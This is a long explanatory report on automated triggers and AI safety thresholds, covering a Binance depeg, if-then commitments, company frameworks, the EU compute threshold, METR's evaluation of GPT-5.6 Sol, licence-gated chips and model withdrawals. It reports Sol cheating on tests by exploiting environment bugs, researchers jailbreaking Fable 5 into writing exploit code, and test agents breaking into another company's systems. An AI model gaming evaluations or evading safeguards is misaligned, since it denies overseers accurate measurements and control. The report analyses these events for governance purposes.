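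USDe, which is meant to stay at $1, fell to about $0.65 on Binance but barely moved on the exchange Curve, according to The Defiant's *Is Binance to Blame?*. The other two were Binance's own tokens for deposits of ether and of another cryptocurrency, SOL. 1Token's *Binance Assets Depeg Amid Market Volatility* lists their lowest prices:

| Token on Binance | Lowest price | Lowest price of the asset it represents |
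|---|---|---|
| WBETH | $430.65 | $3,435 (ether) |
| BNSOL | $34.90 | $168.79 (SOL) |

Binance priced this collateral using trades on its own exchange. A customer with 10,000 USDe and a debt of $8,000 would have appeared to have only $6,500 of collateral, although USDe was still worth about $1 elsewhere. When Binance liquidated such customers, their tokens were sold in the same market that set the price, which could lower the price further and trigger more liquidations, much as AIG's collateral payments led to further demands.

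Traders who would normally have closed these gaps had trouble moving tokens and money between exchanges that evening. According to Cryptonewz (2026), Binance admitted delays in transfers between its own accounts and also blamed the Ethereum blockchain's congestion and high fees.

Binance has denied causing the crash. In the statement reprinted in Deep News' *Binance* (2025), it said the market reached its lowest point at 21:20 to 21:21 UTC and the three tokens fell severely after 21:36. In January 2026 it added that about 75% of liquidations had happened before the collateral prices became faulty. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) also places the start of the crash well before the faulty prices, at 20:50.

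The order of events makes it very unlikely that the faulty prices started the crash. They could still have made it worse for some customers, and AMBCrypto reported that Binance conceded they contributed to some liquidations. If the 75% figure is right, up to a quarter of the liquidations could have involved a faulty price, though many of those customers would probably have lost their positions anyway. Outsiders can't easily check the figure because, as *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) notes, Binance no longer publishes data on individual liquidations.

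Binance paid about $283 million in compensation within two days. According to The Block, customers who had used the three tokens as collateral between 21:36 and 22:16 received the difference between their liquidation price and the market price at midnight. Compensation for Binance's two technical failures that day later totaled more than $328 million. Bloomberg's *Binance Raises Compensation for Customers Liquidated in Selloff* (2025) reported that Binance offered another $300 million to customers whose positions were forcibly liquidated. The larger totals in the press therefore include money for customers whose collateral Binance may have priced correctly.

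Binance had large profits and a record of every account, so it could repay customers quickly, without the user votes that blockchain lending programs such as Compound and Aave needed. But it also chose the price source, ran the market that supplied the prices, carried out the liquidations and decided who deserved compensation, so customers had to rely on its explanation of what had gone wrong.

Days before the crash, Binance announced that it would value WBETH and BNSOL by the assets they represent, but the change evidently came too late. It has since added redemption prices (the amount of the underlying asset that a holder can exchange a token for) to its calculations. It also improved its use of prices from other exchanges and, according to The Block's *Binance pays $283 million in compensation following Friday's depegs, covering user losses* (2025), set a minimum price for USDe in its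 index.

Redemption prices suit WBETH and BNSOL because a brief shortage of buyers on one exchange doesn't change how much ether or SOL a holder can claim. The minimum price for USDe is riskier. It protects customers if the price falls only on Binance, but if Ethena, the company that issues USDe, could no longer pay a dollar for each token, Binance would keep valuing USDe collateral at more than anyone would pay for it.

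## AI safety measures triggered by a test result or a threshold

Companies and governments can't look up how dangerous an AI model is. They have to infer it from test scores or from the amount of computing used to train the model, and some of their strictest safety rules depend on the result. By contrast, when the token USDe fell to $0.65 on Binance, anyone could check another exchange and see that something was wrong with the price.

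### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these rules in 2023, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. An if-then commitment has the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays the model's release or stops developing it. Karnofsky calls X a tripwire capability, and the developer needs a test for it.

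His main example is a model that could coach a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon. He suggested setting the tripwire at a chance of success above 10% for someone with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The developer of such a model would have to ensure that even determined users could not get this help from it, and make it very unlikely that terrorists could steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that could not do both should not even store the model.

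People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can still agree on such a rule. Those who expect danger soon expect the rule to trigger safeguards soon, while sceptics expect it to require little more than testing.

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Karnofsky proposed six tripwires, including the ability to greatly speed up AI research. He looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He excluded threats that society could contain after the first incidents. Banks might respond to AI-assisted fraud, for example, by improving their detection before the losses grew too large.

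Testing whether a model has reached a tripwire is difficult. Nobody can responsibly run the most direct test, which would be to give novices the model and some equipment and see whether they produced a weapon. Testers can substitute a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty, but that is slow and expensive. In 2024 most of them used much easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model is probably safe if it fails an easy test, but it may pass and still be far from the tripwire.

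Suppose 5% of new models have the dangerous capability, and all of them pass a biology quiz. If 10% of the harmless models also pass, a pass raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to about 34%. Once models in general know more biology and 90% of the harmless ones pass the same quiz, a pass raises that chance only from 5% to about 5.5%.

Karnofsky suggested that developers add safeguards when a model nears the tripwire, before the model clearly crosses it. He also suggested preparing "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one test, the model would guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. If a model passed, no practical test could show that it was safe, and he thought developers should arguably assume a strong possibility that it was unsafe.

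Hard tests take time, though. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, supported a long laboratory trial of biological risk and found that more powerful models were available before such studies finished. A trial's result can therefore arrive a whole generation of models late, a much longer delay than that of the English speed cameras, which applied a limit that was ten seconds old.

### What happens without a decision

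People make most of the decisions under company safety policies, even though the policies read like automatic triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. If a model reaches Critical, the company must halt further development until it specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

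People still have to decide whether a model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

Fully automatic triggers exist at a much smaller scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that check the reasoning and actions of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, and stop a task that appears unauthorised. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but when another company's software runs the model directly, the task just stops. OpenAI warned that the monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity. The user can usually start again, so a false trigger does little harm unless the task had been running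 for hours.

Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU have begun to require developers of the most advanced models to publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These rules largely let developers choose what triggers their safety measures, and a developer can comply without promising to halt.

### The EU's compute threshold

The EU's AI Act contains one trigger based on a single number. The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

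A common estimate of the number of operations is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the words or parts of words in its training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters it needs 1.08 × 10²⁵ and crosses it.

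The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. In its notification, the developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is still presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which lets it correct cases the threshold misses.

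This is a sensible use of a crude signal. A developer can calculate the number before training begins, so it has time to prepare, and a false trigger leads to testing and paperwork instead of a ban. HMRC also made families prove they were eligible for child benefit, but a company that can afford to train such a model can answer these demands much more easily than a family can.

Compute is only an indirect measure of danger, though, and a fixed threshold goes out of date, as the Dow's 350-point threshold did. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved each year, a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations would need only 2.5 × 10²⁴ two years later and would no longer cross the threshold.

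The three rules divide the work between the trigger and people as follows.

| Rule | Signal | What follows automatically | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | A presumption of systemic risk and extra duties | Whether the developer has rebutted the presumption |
| OpenAI's framework | A finding that a model is at Critical | A halt to development, on paper | Whether the model is at Critical, and which safeguards are enough |
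| Astra's monitors | A reading of the model's reasoning and actions | The task pauses or stops | Whether to continue, where a user can review it |

### How the scoring can decide the result

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and found that the result depended on how it scored cheating (METR, 2026). METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task did not allow. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

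| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Under METR's usual method, Sol would not trigger a hypothetical rule that required stronger safeguards at 40 hours. It would trigger the rule under either alternative method, although all three estimates come from the same test runs. A second laboratory repeating the tests would also have to choose between these methods.

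None of the methods is clearly right. Scoring cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly, while scoring it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

A rule could instead require safeguards whenever the upper end of the confidence interval reaches 40 hours. Sol would then trigger the rule however METR scored the cheating, so the dispute over scoring would not affect the outcome. But an interval that extends to 11,400 hours would trigger almost any threshold, so a noisy test could lead to safeguards for a model that is far from dangerous.

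METR instead used Sol's scores on other tests and the long-term trend in AI to conclude that the model was not far beyond existing ones and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. This seems reasonable, but OpenAI supplied those scores and had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR said it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

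The tools a model can use during a test also affect its score. Suppose a model scores 60% with a standard setup used for every company's models and 95% with tools its developer built for it. It would reach a 90% trigger only with the developer's tools. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies' models, but the higher score is usually more relevant for a safety trigger, because people who misuse a model will also give it the best tools they can find. Karnofsky likewise advised testers to get the best performance they could, and OpenAI defines its Critical cyber level for a model equipped with tools.

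Test questions can also be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test with 500 problems. The audit examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, had test cases that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the whole test. If their test cases rejected every correct solution, a perfect model would score about 84%, and a trigger set at 90% could never take effect.

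Models may also have seen test problems during training, which raises their scores. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI worried about this contamination and built another test from 20 more recent flaws. A model or its developer may also influence a test result, so these triggers can fail through manipulation as well as honest error.

### Acting when nobody can rule out the danger

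On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. A model is at that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

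OpenAI had a few days of internal test results and expert opinions on its Astra model. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it still called the evidence preliminary, but it had already paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and begun monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

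On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led assessments, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. By OpenAI's account, then, the August decision was not a false trigger. But one correct alarm is little evidence of how often such alarms would be false, and OpenAI made both judgments itself.

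Acting on a possibility accepts more false triggers in return for fewer missed ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the costs. OpenAI's framework covers harms as large as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose that releasing a Critical model without extra safeguards carries a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, an expected loss of $2 billion. If a delay costs $100 million and prevents that loss, it pays for itself once the chance that the model is at Critical exceeds

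$100 million / $2 billion = 5%.

If the chance of danger were exactly 5%, the policy would still break even, although 19 out of 20 delays would come from false triggers. A company that delayed a model only when it was at least 90% sure of the danger would save money on most models but risk a disaster with the rest.

The weakness of this approach is that the uncertainty may never end. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping people make chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, described this uncertainty in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

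A precaution that starts when nobody can rule out a danger may stay in force for years. Anthropic can accept this because ASL-3 turned out to be affordable, but few companies would accept a halt to development on the same terms.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and about a dozen companies now have similar policies. The original policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, implicitly required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic removed the pledge when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

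The pledge always had exceptions. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the first version had one for an extreme emergency. From the second version on, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. Karnofsky conceded that the pledge could easily be mistaken for a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

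Anthropic said it made the change partly because its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but this did not show that they were dangerous. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results persuade few people, and politicians had become more interested in economic growth and competition. It also said that no company could put some of the future safeguards in place alone, and cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which considered it currently impossible to protect a model's weights against the most capable states. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers could take the lead.

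Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the policy would have required it to pause or slow down. He felt enormous pressure to conclude from the tests that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions, but its leaders expected a reasonable probability of crossing such thresholds within two years.

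Anthropic faced one of those difficult decisions two weeks before the rewrite. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) recorded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. This was sensible, because a report is far less disruptive than a pause and Anthropic could publish one without first settling whether the model had crossed the threshold.

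Under the new policy, Anthropic keeps the ASL-3 protections whatever competitors do. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including those it uses only internally. It also sets itself public, nonbinding safety goals. A later update states explicitly that the company remains free to pause.

### Should the trigger be binding?

Anthropic's change is also evidence for the commitment problem described earlier, in which an enforcer waives a burdensome penalty when the time comes to impose it. Anthropic dropped the pause before it had to impose it, but after it could see that it was approaching the higher thresholds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was replacing hard commitments with arguments that it found reasonable itself, and that it had already changed some requirements when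 they became inconvenient.

Williams and Freund argue that an actual pause would have sent a credible warning to the public and governments. A report that admits an unacceptable risk while defending a model's release is unlikely to get the same reaction. They still came to see the rewrite more favourably, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They thought it better for the company to admit that it would not pause than to maintain a promise it would not honour.

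Karnofsky credits the old policy with much of Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to break its own rules. The protection required work from many departments with other priorities, and a public requirement got them to cooperate. He thinks that public goals and the prospect of embarrassment can achieve most of the same results without the threat of a pause. This is plausible for achievable goals but untested for safeguards that would make a company lose its lead.

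The strongest conclusion from Anthropic's experience is that a company cannot reliably bind itself. Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests, interpreted the results, would have borne the cost of the pause, and could rewrite the policy. OpenAI is in the same position. According to Constantin, it was rewriting its framework in August 2026, while Astra was approaching the Critical level. A binding trigger needs a signal that the company facing the penalty does not control.

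A law with independent testers would provide that, and it would reduce the fear of falling behind by applying to competitors too. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that voluntary commitments would not be enough and that regulators should eventually be stricter with developers than developers would be with themselves. But a law would not make the tests clearer. If it had required a halt at a time horizon of 40 hours, the decision to halt Sol would have depended on a scoring rule that METR itself did not trust.

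The main argument for judging several kinds of evidence together is that one faulty result is then less likely to decide the outcome. OpenAI's September finding on Astra combined public tests, newer private ones and expert-led attacks on real software. A leaked test question could distort one of these without much affecting the others. Safeguards can also apply at several stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes isolated test environments during research, close monitoring of internal use and further safeguards after release, so a missed trigger at one stage need not leave a model unprotected.

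However, judgement gives a company more room to reach the conclusion it wants. Anthropic writes its own risk reports and grades its own progress. The February policy required outside review only if a model could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in sensitive fields and Anthropic had also removed significant parts of the report. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review in other cases.

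A better rule would require stronger evidence for more disruptive actions. A high score, or a failure to rule out a danger, could automatically trigger measures that are easy to reverse, such as tighter security, restricted access and further tests. Reviewers outside the company would then have a fixed time to decide whether to halt development for a long period, and the temporary measures would stay in force if the reviewers missed the deadline. The company would have less reason to hide a high score, because the score alone could not stop its work for years. Shutting down a model that people already depend on should also require more evidence.

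## AI chips that stop without a valid licence

Researchers have proposed AI chips that slow down or stop without a valid operating licence. A regulator or a group of governments would issue the licence, a signed permission that expires after a set time. The researchers proposed this because an AI company can rewrite its own safety policy but could not easily change a rule built into the chips it buys.

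A speed camera triggers a penalty when it detects an offence, whereas a chip with an operating licence stops unless someone keeps confirming that it may run. Any interruption to those confirmations can therefore stop the chip, even if its owner has broken no rule.

### How the licence would work

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design based on public-key cryptography. The issuer signs licences with a secret private key. The chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. Renewal takes four steps:

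1. The chip generates a nonce, a long random number that it uses only once, and the chip's owner passes it to the issuer.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that number and sends it back.
3. The chip checks the signature and, if it is valid, adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and at zero the chip stops.

The nonce ties a licence to one request, so nobody can use the same licence twice. Because the chip counts operations instead of hours, a licence that covers a week at full speed lasts two weeks at half speed.

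Petrie compares this to a dead man's switch, like the handle that stops a train when the driver lets go. He rejects a remote "off" command because a stolen chip may be in an unknown place with no internet connection. That is a good reason, but honest owners must also keep renewing their licences.

Petrie proposes spreading the check across the chip in thousands of small circuits, each with its own allowance and control over an essential operation. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Having so many circuits makes tampering very difficult, but an honest owner needs all of them to work. If each of 10,000 circuits had a one-in-a-million chance of wrongly blocking its operation, about 1% of chips would have a fault.

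### From export licences to a global pause

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an influential early proposal for "on-chip governance" in January 2024. CNAS (2024) presented the approach as a way to reduce national security risks while protecting users' privacy. As a small first step, it suggested adding an early form of operating licence to chips exported to countries where smuggling was likely, through an update to their firmware (basic control software). The operating licence would follow the terms of the export licence.

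O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, treat chips that need a licence to run as a future option, for use if the risks justify it or a buyer is hard to trust. They think hardware is a practical place to enforce rules because few companies make the most advanced chips. High-end AI chips for data centres were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule could target them without affecting most electronics.

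*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device that rival countries could all trust. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that could enforce rules about training. The chip's owner or a quorum of states could set those rules, depending on the arrangement. The second processor would block the chip unless it received a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months. The design would be public so that every country could inspect it.

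*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, September 2025) includes licences in a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on training runs above a set amount of computing. The plan also includes a register of chips and controls on their production and export. Governments could begin a pause by refusing to renew licences for large training runs.

Only some of the parts needed for such chips exist. Nvidia's AI training chips already contain secure cryptographic modules, as CNAS noted in January 2024. In November 2023, researchers used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, though not of the chip itself. Petrie's circuits would have to be built into a new generation of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that some mechanisms are not ready, especially those that require changes to hardware. Petrie and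 colleagues are confident that some version of their mechanism is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security. Research could take 18 months to four years, and it might take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

### What the US bill requires

The Chip Security Act, the main American bill in this area, deals with smuggling. As introduced in 2025, it would have required advanced chips to verify their location and required officials to study ways of modifying illegally acquired chips. That study could have led to a kill switch, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*.

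Later versions of the bill were milder. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced one on 26 March 2026, and CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) explained that exporters might comply with it through on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. In June the bill's House sponsor offered a text for the annual defence bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) specified that nothing in the section directs the Commerce Department to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch". If a check failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, the department could require a report after allowing reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

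By November, the Senate's version of the defence bill contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that negotiators agreed in early December to include the act in the final version with minimal changes. Congress still had to pass the bill. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so it would not create an operating licence.

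Location checks can also be wrong. In one common method, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Congestion delays the reply and raises this limit, so an honest owner may be unable to prove that a chip is in the right country. Under Huizenga's text, this failure could lead to a report, but it could stop the chip if a licence depended on the same check.

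### When no licence arrives

The chip in Petrie's design cannot distinguish a pause ordered by governments from a lost signing key or a cut cable, and it stops in all three cases. The people who run the system therefore have to make accidental stops rare.

Losing the private key would be the worst accident. Petrie warns that if every copy were destroyed, the chips would never work again. The factory would build the matching public key into the circuits, so nobody could replace it later. He recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each extra copy is another one to steal. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of destruction and a 1% chance of theft, independently of the others. With three copies, the chance of losing them all falls to one in a million, but the chance of at least one theft rises to about 3%. Encryption makes a stolen copy less useful, but someone then has to protect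 the encryption key too.

Petrie also suggests using a different key for each batch of chips. Suppose there are a million chips and each key has a 0.1% chance of being lost in a year. With one key, there is a 0.1% chance that all million chips stop. With 100 keys for 10,000 chips each, the chance that at least one batch stops is about 10%. The expected number of chips that stop is 1,000 a year in both cases, but a company that loses the use of 10,000 chips may be able to move its work to other chips, which is impossible if they all stop. Separate keys help much less if the issuer keeps them all in one vault.

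Petrie recommends licences that last several days, so that engineers have time to restore a cut connection. The owner could also send requests by satellite or carry them to the issuer on a storage device. However, a longer licence lets a chip keep running for longer after the issuer decides to stop it. A week's delay matters little in a training run that takes months, but it is far too long if the chip is running a cyberattack.

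A longer licence would not help after a power cut, because in Petrie's design the allowance returns to zero whenever the chip is switched on. If a storm cut the power for a minute and the network for two days, a data centre with a week of permission left would still lose two days of work. Backup batteries would help more, since they would keep the chips on.

With Petrie and colleagues' three-month interval, chips would keep working through almost any network failure, but a faulty compulsory update could disable every chip that installed it, as CrowdStrike's file did to Windows computers. The sender could release updates in stages, but only if the chips' deadlines were far enough apart.

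The most useful remedy may be to let some work continue without a licence. Petrie and colleagues' proposals include "irrevocably allowed workloads" and a maximum cluster size for small-scale uses. A hospital that reads scans on eight chips could then keep working during an outage. A developer still could not train a leading model, which can take more than 100,000 chips, according to O'Gara and colleagues. Because the permission is irrevocable, an issuer that came under political pressure could not withdraw it.

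Slowing the chip would have a similar effect. At a tenth of normal speed, a two-second scan would take 20 seconds, but a three-month training run would take two and a half years. Both remedies would limit the harm from every cause of wrongful shutdown, including ones nobody has predicted. They would not stop someone from running an existing dangerous model on a few chips, so the unlicensed allowance would have to stay small.

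### How many signers should have to agree

If a single office issues the licences, it can stop every chip by making a mistake, losing its key or giving in to pressure. Petrie proposes a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to sign a licence.

Suppose there are five signers. At each renewal, each has a 5% chance of being unavailable and a 1% chance of being compromised, meaning that someone can make it sign a licence it should refuse. If three signatures are necessary, an honest owner's chip stops when at least three signers are unavailable. The chance of this is

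10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%.

A false permission needs at least three compromised signers. The same formula, with 0.01 in place of 0.05, gives a probability of about 0.001% that this happens. The other possible rules compare as follows.

| Signatures required out of five | Chance of wrongful shutdown | Chance of false permission |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.00003% | 4.9% |
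| Two | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| Three | 0.12% | 0.001% |
| Four | 2.3% | 0.000005% |
| Five | 23% | 0.00000001% |

A single signer would give a 5% chance of a wrongful shutdown and a 1% chance of a false permission. Requiring three signatures out of five makes both errors much less likely. The best number of signatures depends on how harmful each error is. With these figures, three are better than two if a false permission does more than about 1.2 times the harm of a wrongful shutdown, and four are better than three only if it does more than about 2,200 times the harm.

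Even a 0.12% chance of failure per renewal adds up when renewals are frequent. If a chip renews daily and has only one attempt each time, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year is about 35%. With weekly renewals, it is about 6%. A chip that requests its next licence well before the old one expires can try several times, which lowers the risk if the signers' outages are short.

Shared faults make wrongful shutdowns more likely, as they do with sensors. If all five signers used the same cloud provider, and it was down at one renewal in 200, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would rise from 0.12% to about 0.6%.

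Signers can also refuse on purpose. If three of the five must sign, at least three have to refuse to stop a chip. The risk therefore depends on how many separate governments or organisations control the signers, because five agencies of one government may all follow the same order.

This could be difficult in an international agreement. Each country may want a veto over its rivals' training runs, which requires every country to sign. Any one of them can then stop everyone else's chips, and with the figures above, ordinary unavailability alone would stop 23% of renewals. Countries that want reliable chips would have to accept that the others can sometimes outvote them.

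### Nvidia's objection

Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, opposes any such control. It argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that kill switches and built-in backdoors "create single points of failure" and would help hackers. Its chips run in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars. The company compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption device that had built-in access for the government and was found by researchers to have serious flaws.

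The Center for Cybersecurity Policy similarly warns that a shutdown could put lives at risk where a system has no proper backup, and that attackers who found a flaw could disable American chips on a large scale.

Nvidia also has a commercial interest, though that does not make its technical argument wrong. Foreign customers may prefer a chip that another country's government cannot stop. According to Eastland, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. A year earlier, it had successfully led lobbying against a bill that would have given American buyers first claim on its AI chips.

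Supporters reply that the danger depends on the design. In December 2024 CNAS pointed to Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that allows only legitimate operating systems to run and helps deter theft. O'Gara and colleagues add that better monitoring could reduce the need for wider export bans and so let chipmakers sell in countries that might otherwise be closed to them. Petrie's design differs from a secret backdoor because owners would know about the licence and nobody could send the chip a hidden command to stop.

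The comparison with Apple is only partly convincing. The Secure Enclave mainly protects owners from thieves, while an operating licence lets someone else overrule the owner. Nvidia made the same distinction about "find my phone" features, which the user controls.

Nvidia is right that one issuer with one key would be a single point of failure. A quorum largely solves that problem, and allowing small-scale use without a licence would protect most hospital scanners. Neither helps if the licence circuit has a design flaw, because every chip of that generation would share the flaw and a software update could not change the circuit. Petrie suggests putting several different circuit designs on each chip. That makes unauthorised use harder, but any one circuit could still spoil the chip's work by wrongly rejecting a valid licence, so honest owners' chips could fail in more ways.

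Nvidia has since moved closer to Congress's position on tracking chips. In early December 2026, it said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its chip-location software, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. This is a much smaller concession than accepting an operating licence, because a tracking error does not by itself stop any work.

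### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, acknowledges this limit in a related design, where an AI agent needs signed evidence before it can take a risky action. To release new software, for example, the agent needs separate signed statements from a testing service, a code review system and a security scanner. The control system checks the signatures, but it will still accept a wrong statement from the testing service if the signature is valid.

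Unlike the five signers in the quorum, these three sources cannot replace one another, because each confirms a different fact. The agent cannot act if any of them is missing. If each were independently unavailable 5% of the time, the system would block about 14% of legitimate releases.

Salfeld-Nebgen also gives each statement an expiry time, which limits how old the evidence can be. The facts can still change before it expires. For example, a chip may be in the right country when its owner receives a one-week licence and be moved out the next day.

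The issuer of an operating licence would have the same problem, because it would probably rely on other people's statements about where a chip was, how much training it had done or how a model had scored. If METR signed its estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the signature would prove that METR had produced the number, but it would not settle how to score the cheating. Petrie leaves how issuers should decide outside the scope of his design, and his circuits would carry out a bad decision as reliably as a good one.

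A quorum would not correct a bad decision if all its members relied on the same evidence. If five signers relied on the same test, and it wrongly rated safe models as dangerous 2% of the time, they would refuse at least 2% of the licences they should grant, about 17 times the rate of failures caused by unavailable signers. It would be better if one signer ran its own tests on the model while another inspected the data centre.

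## Emergency shutdown and withdrawal of AI models in 2026

AI chips do not yet need an operating licence, so stopping a model in use takes a government order or a decision by the company that runs it. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models because of a finding that the company disputed. Two weeks later, OpenAI staff let a test continue after a genuine warning, and the AI agents in the test then broke into another company's systems.

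### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was for the public. Its classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests, diverted risky questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks.

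Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time with no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

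The order depended on users' nationality, which Anthropic had no reliable way to check in real time. The company shut off both models for everyone because that was the only way to be sure of obeying.

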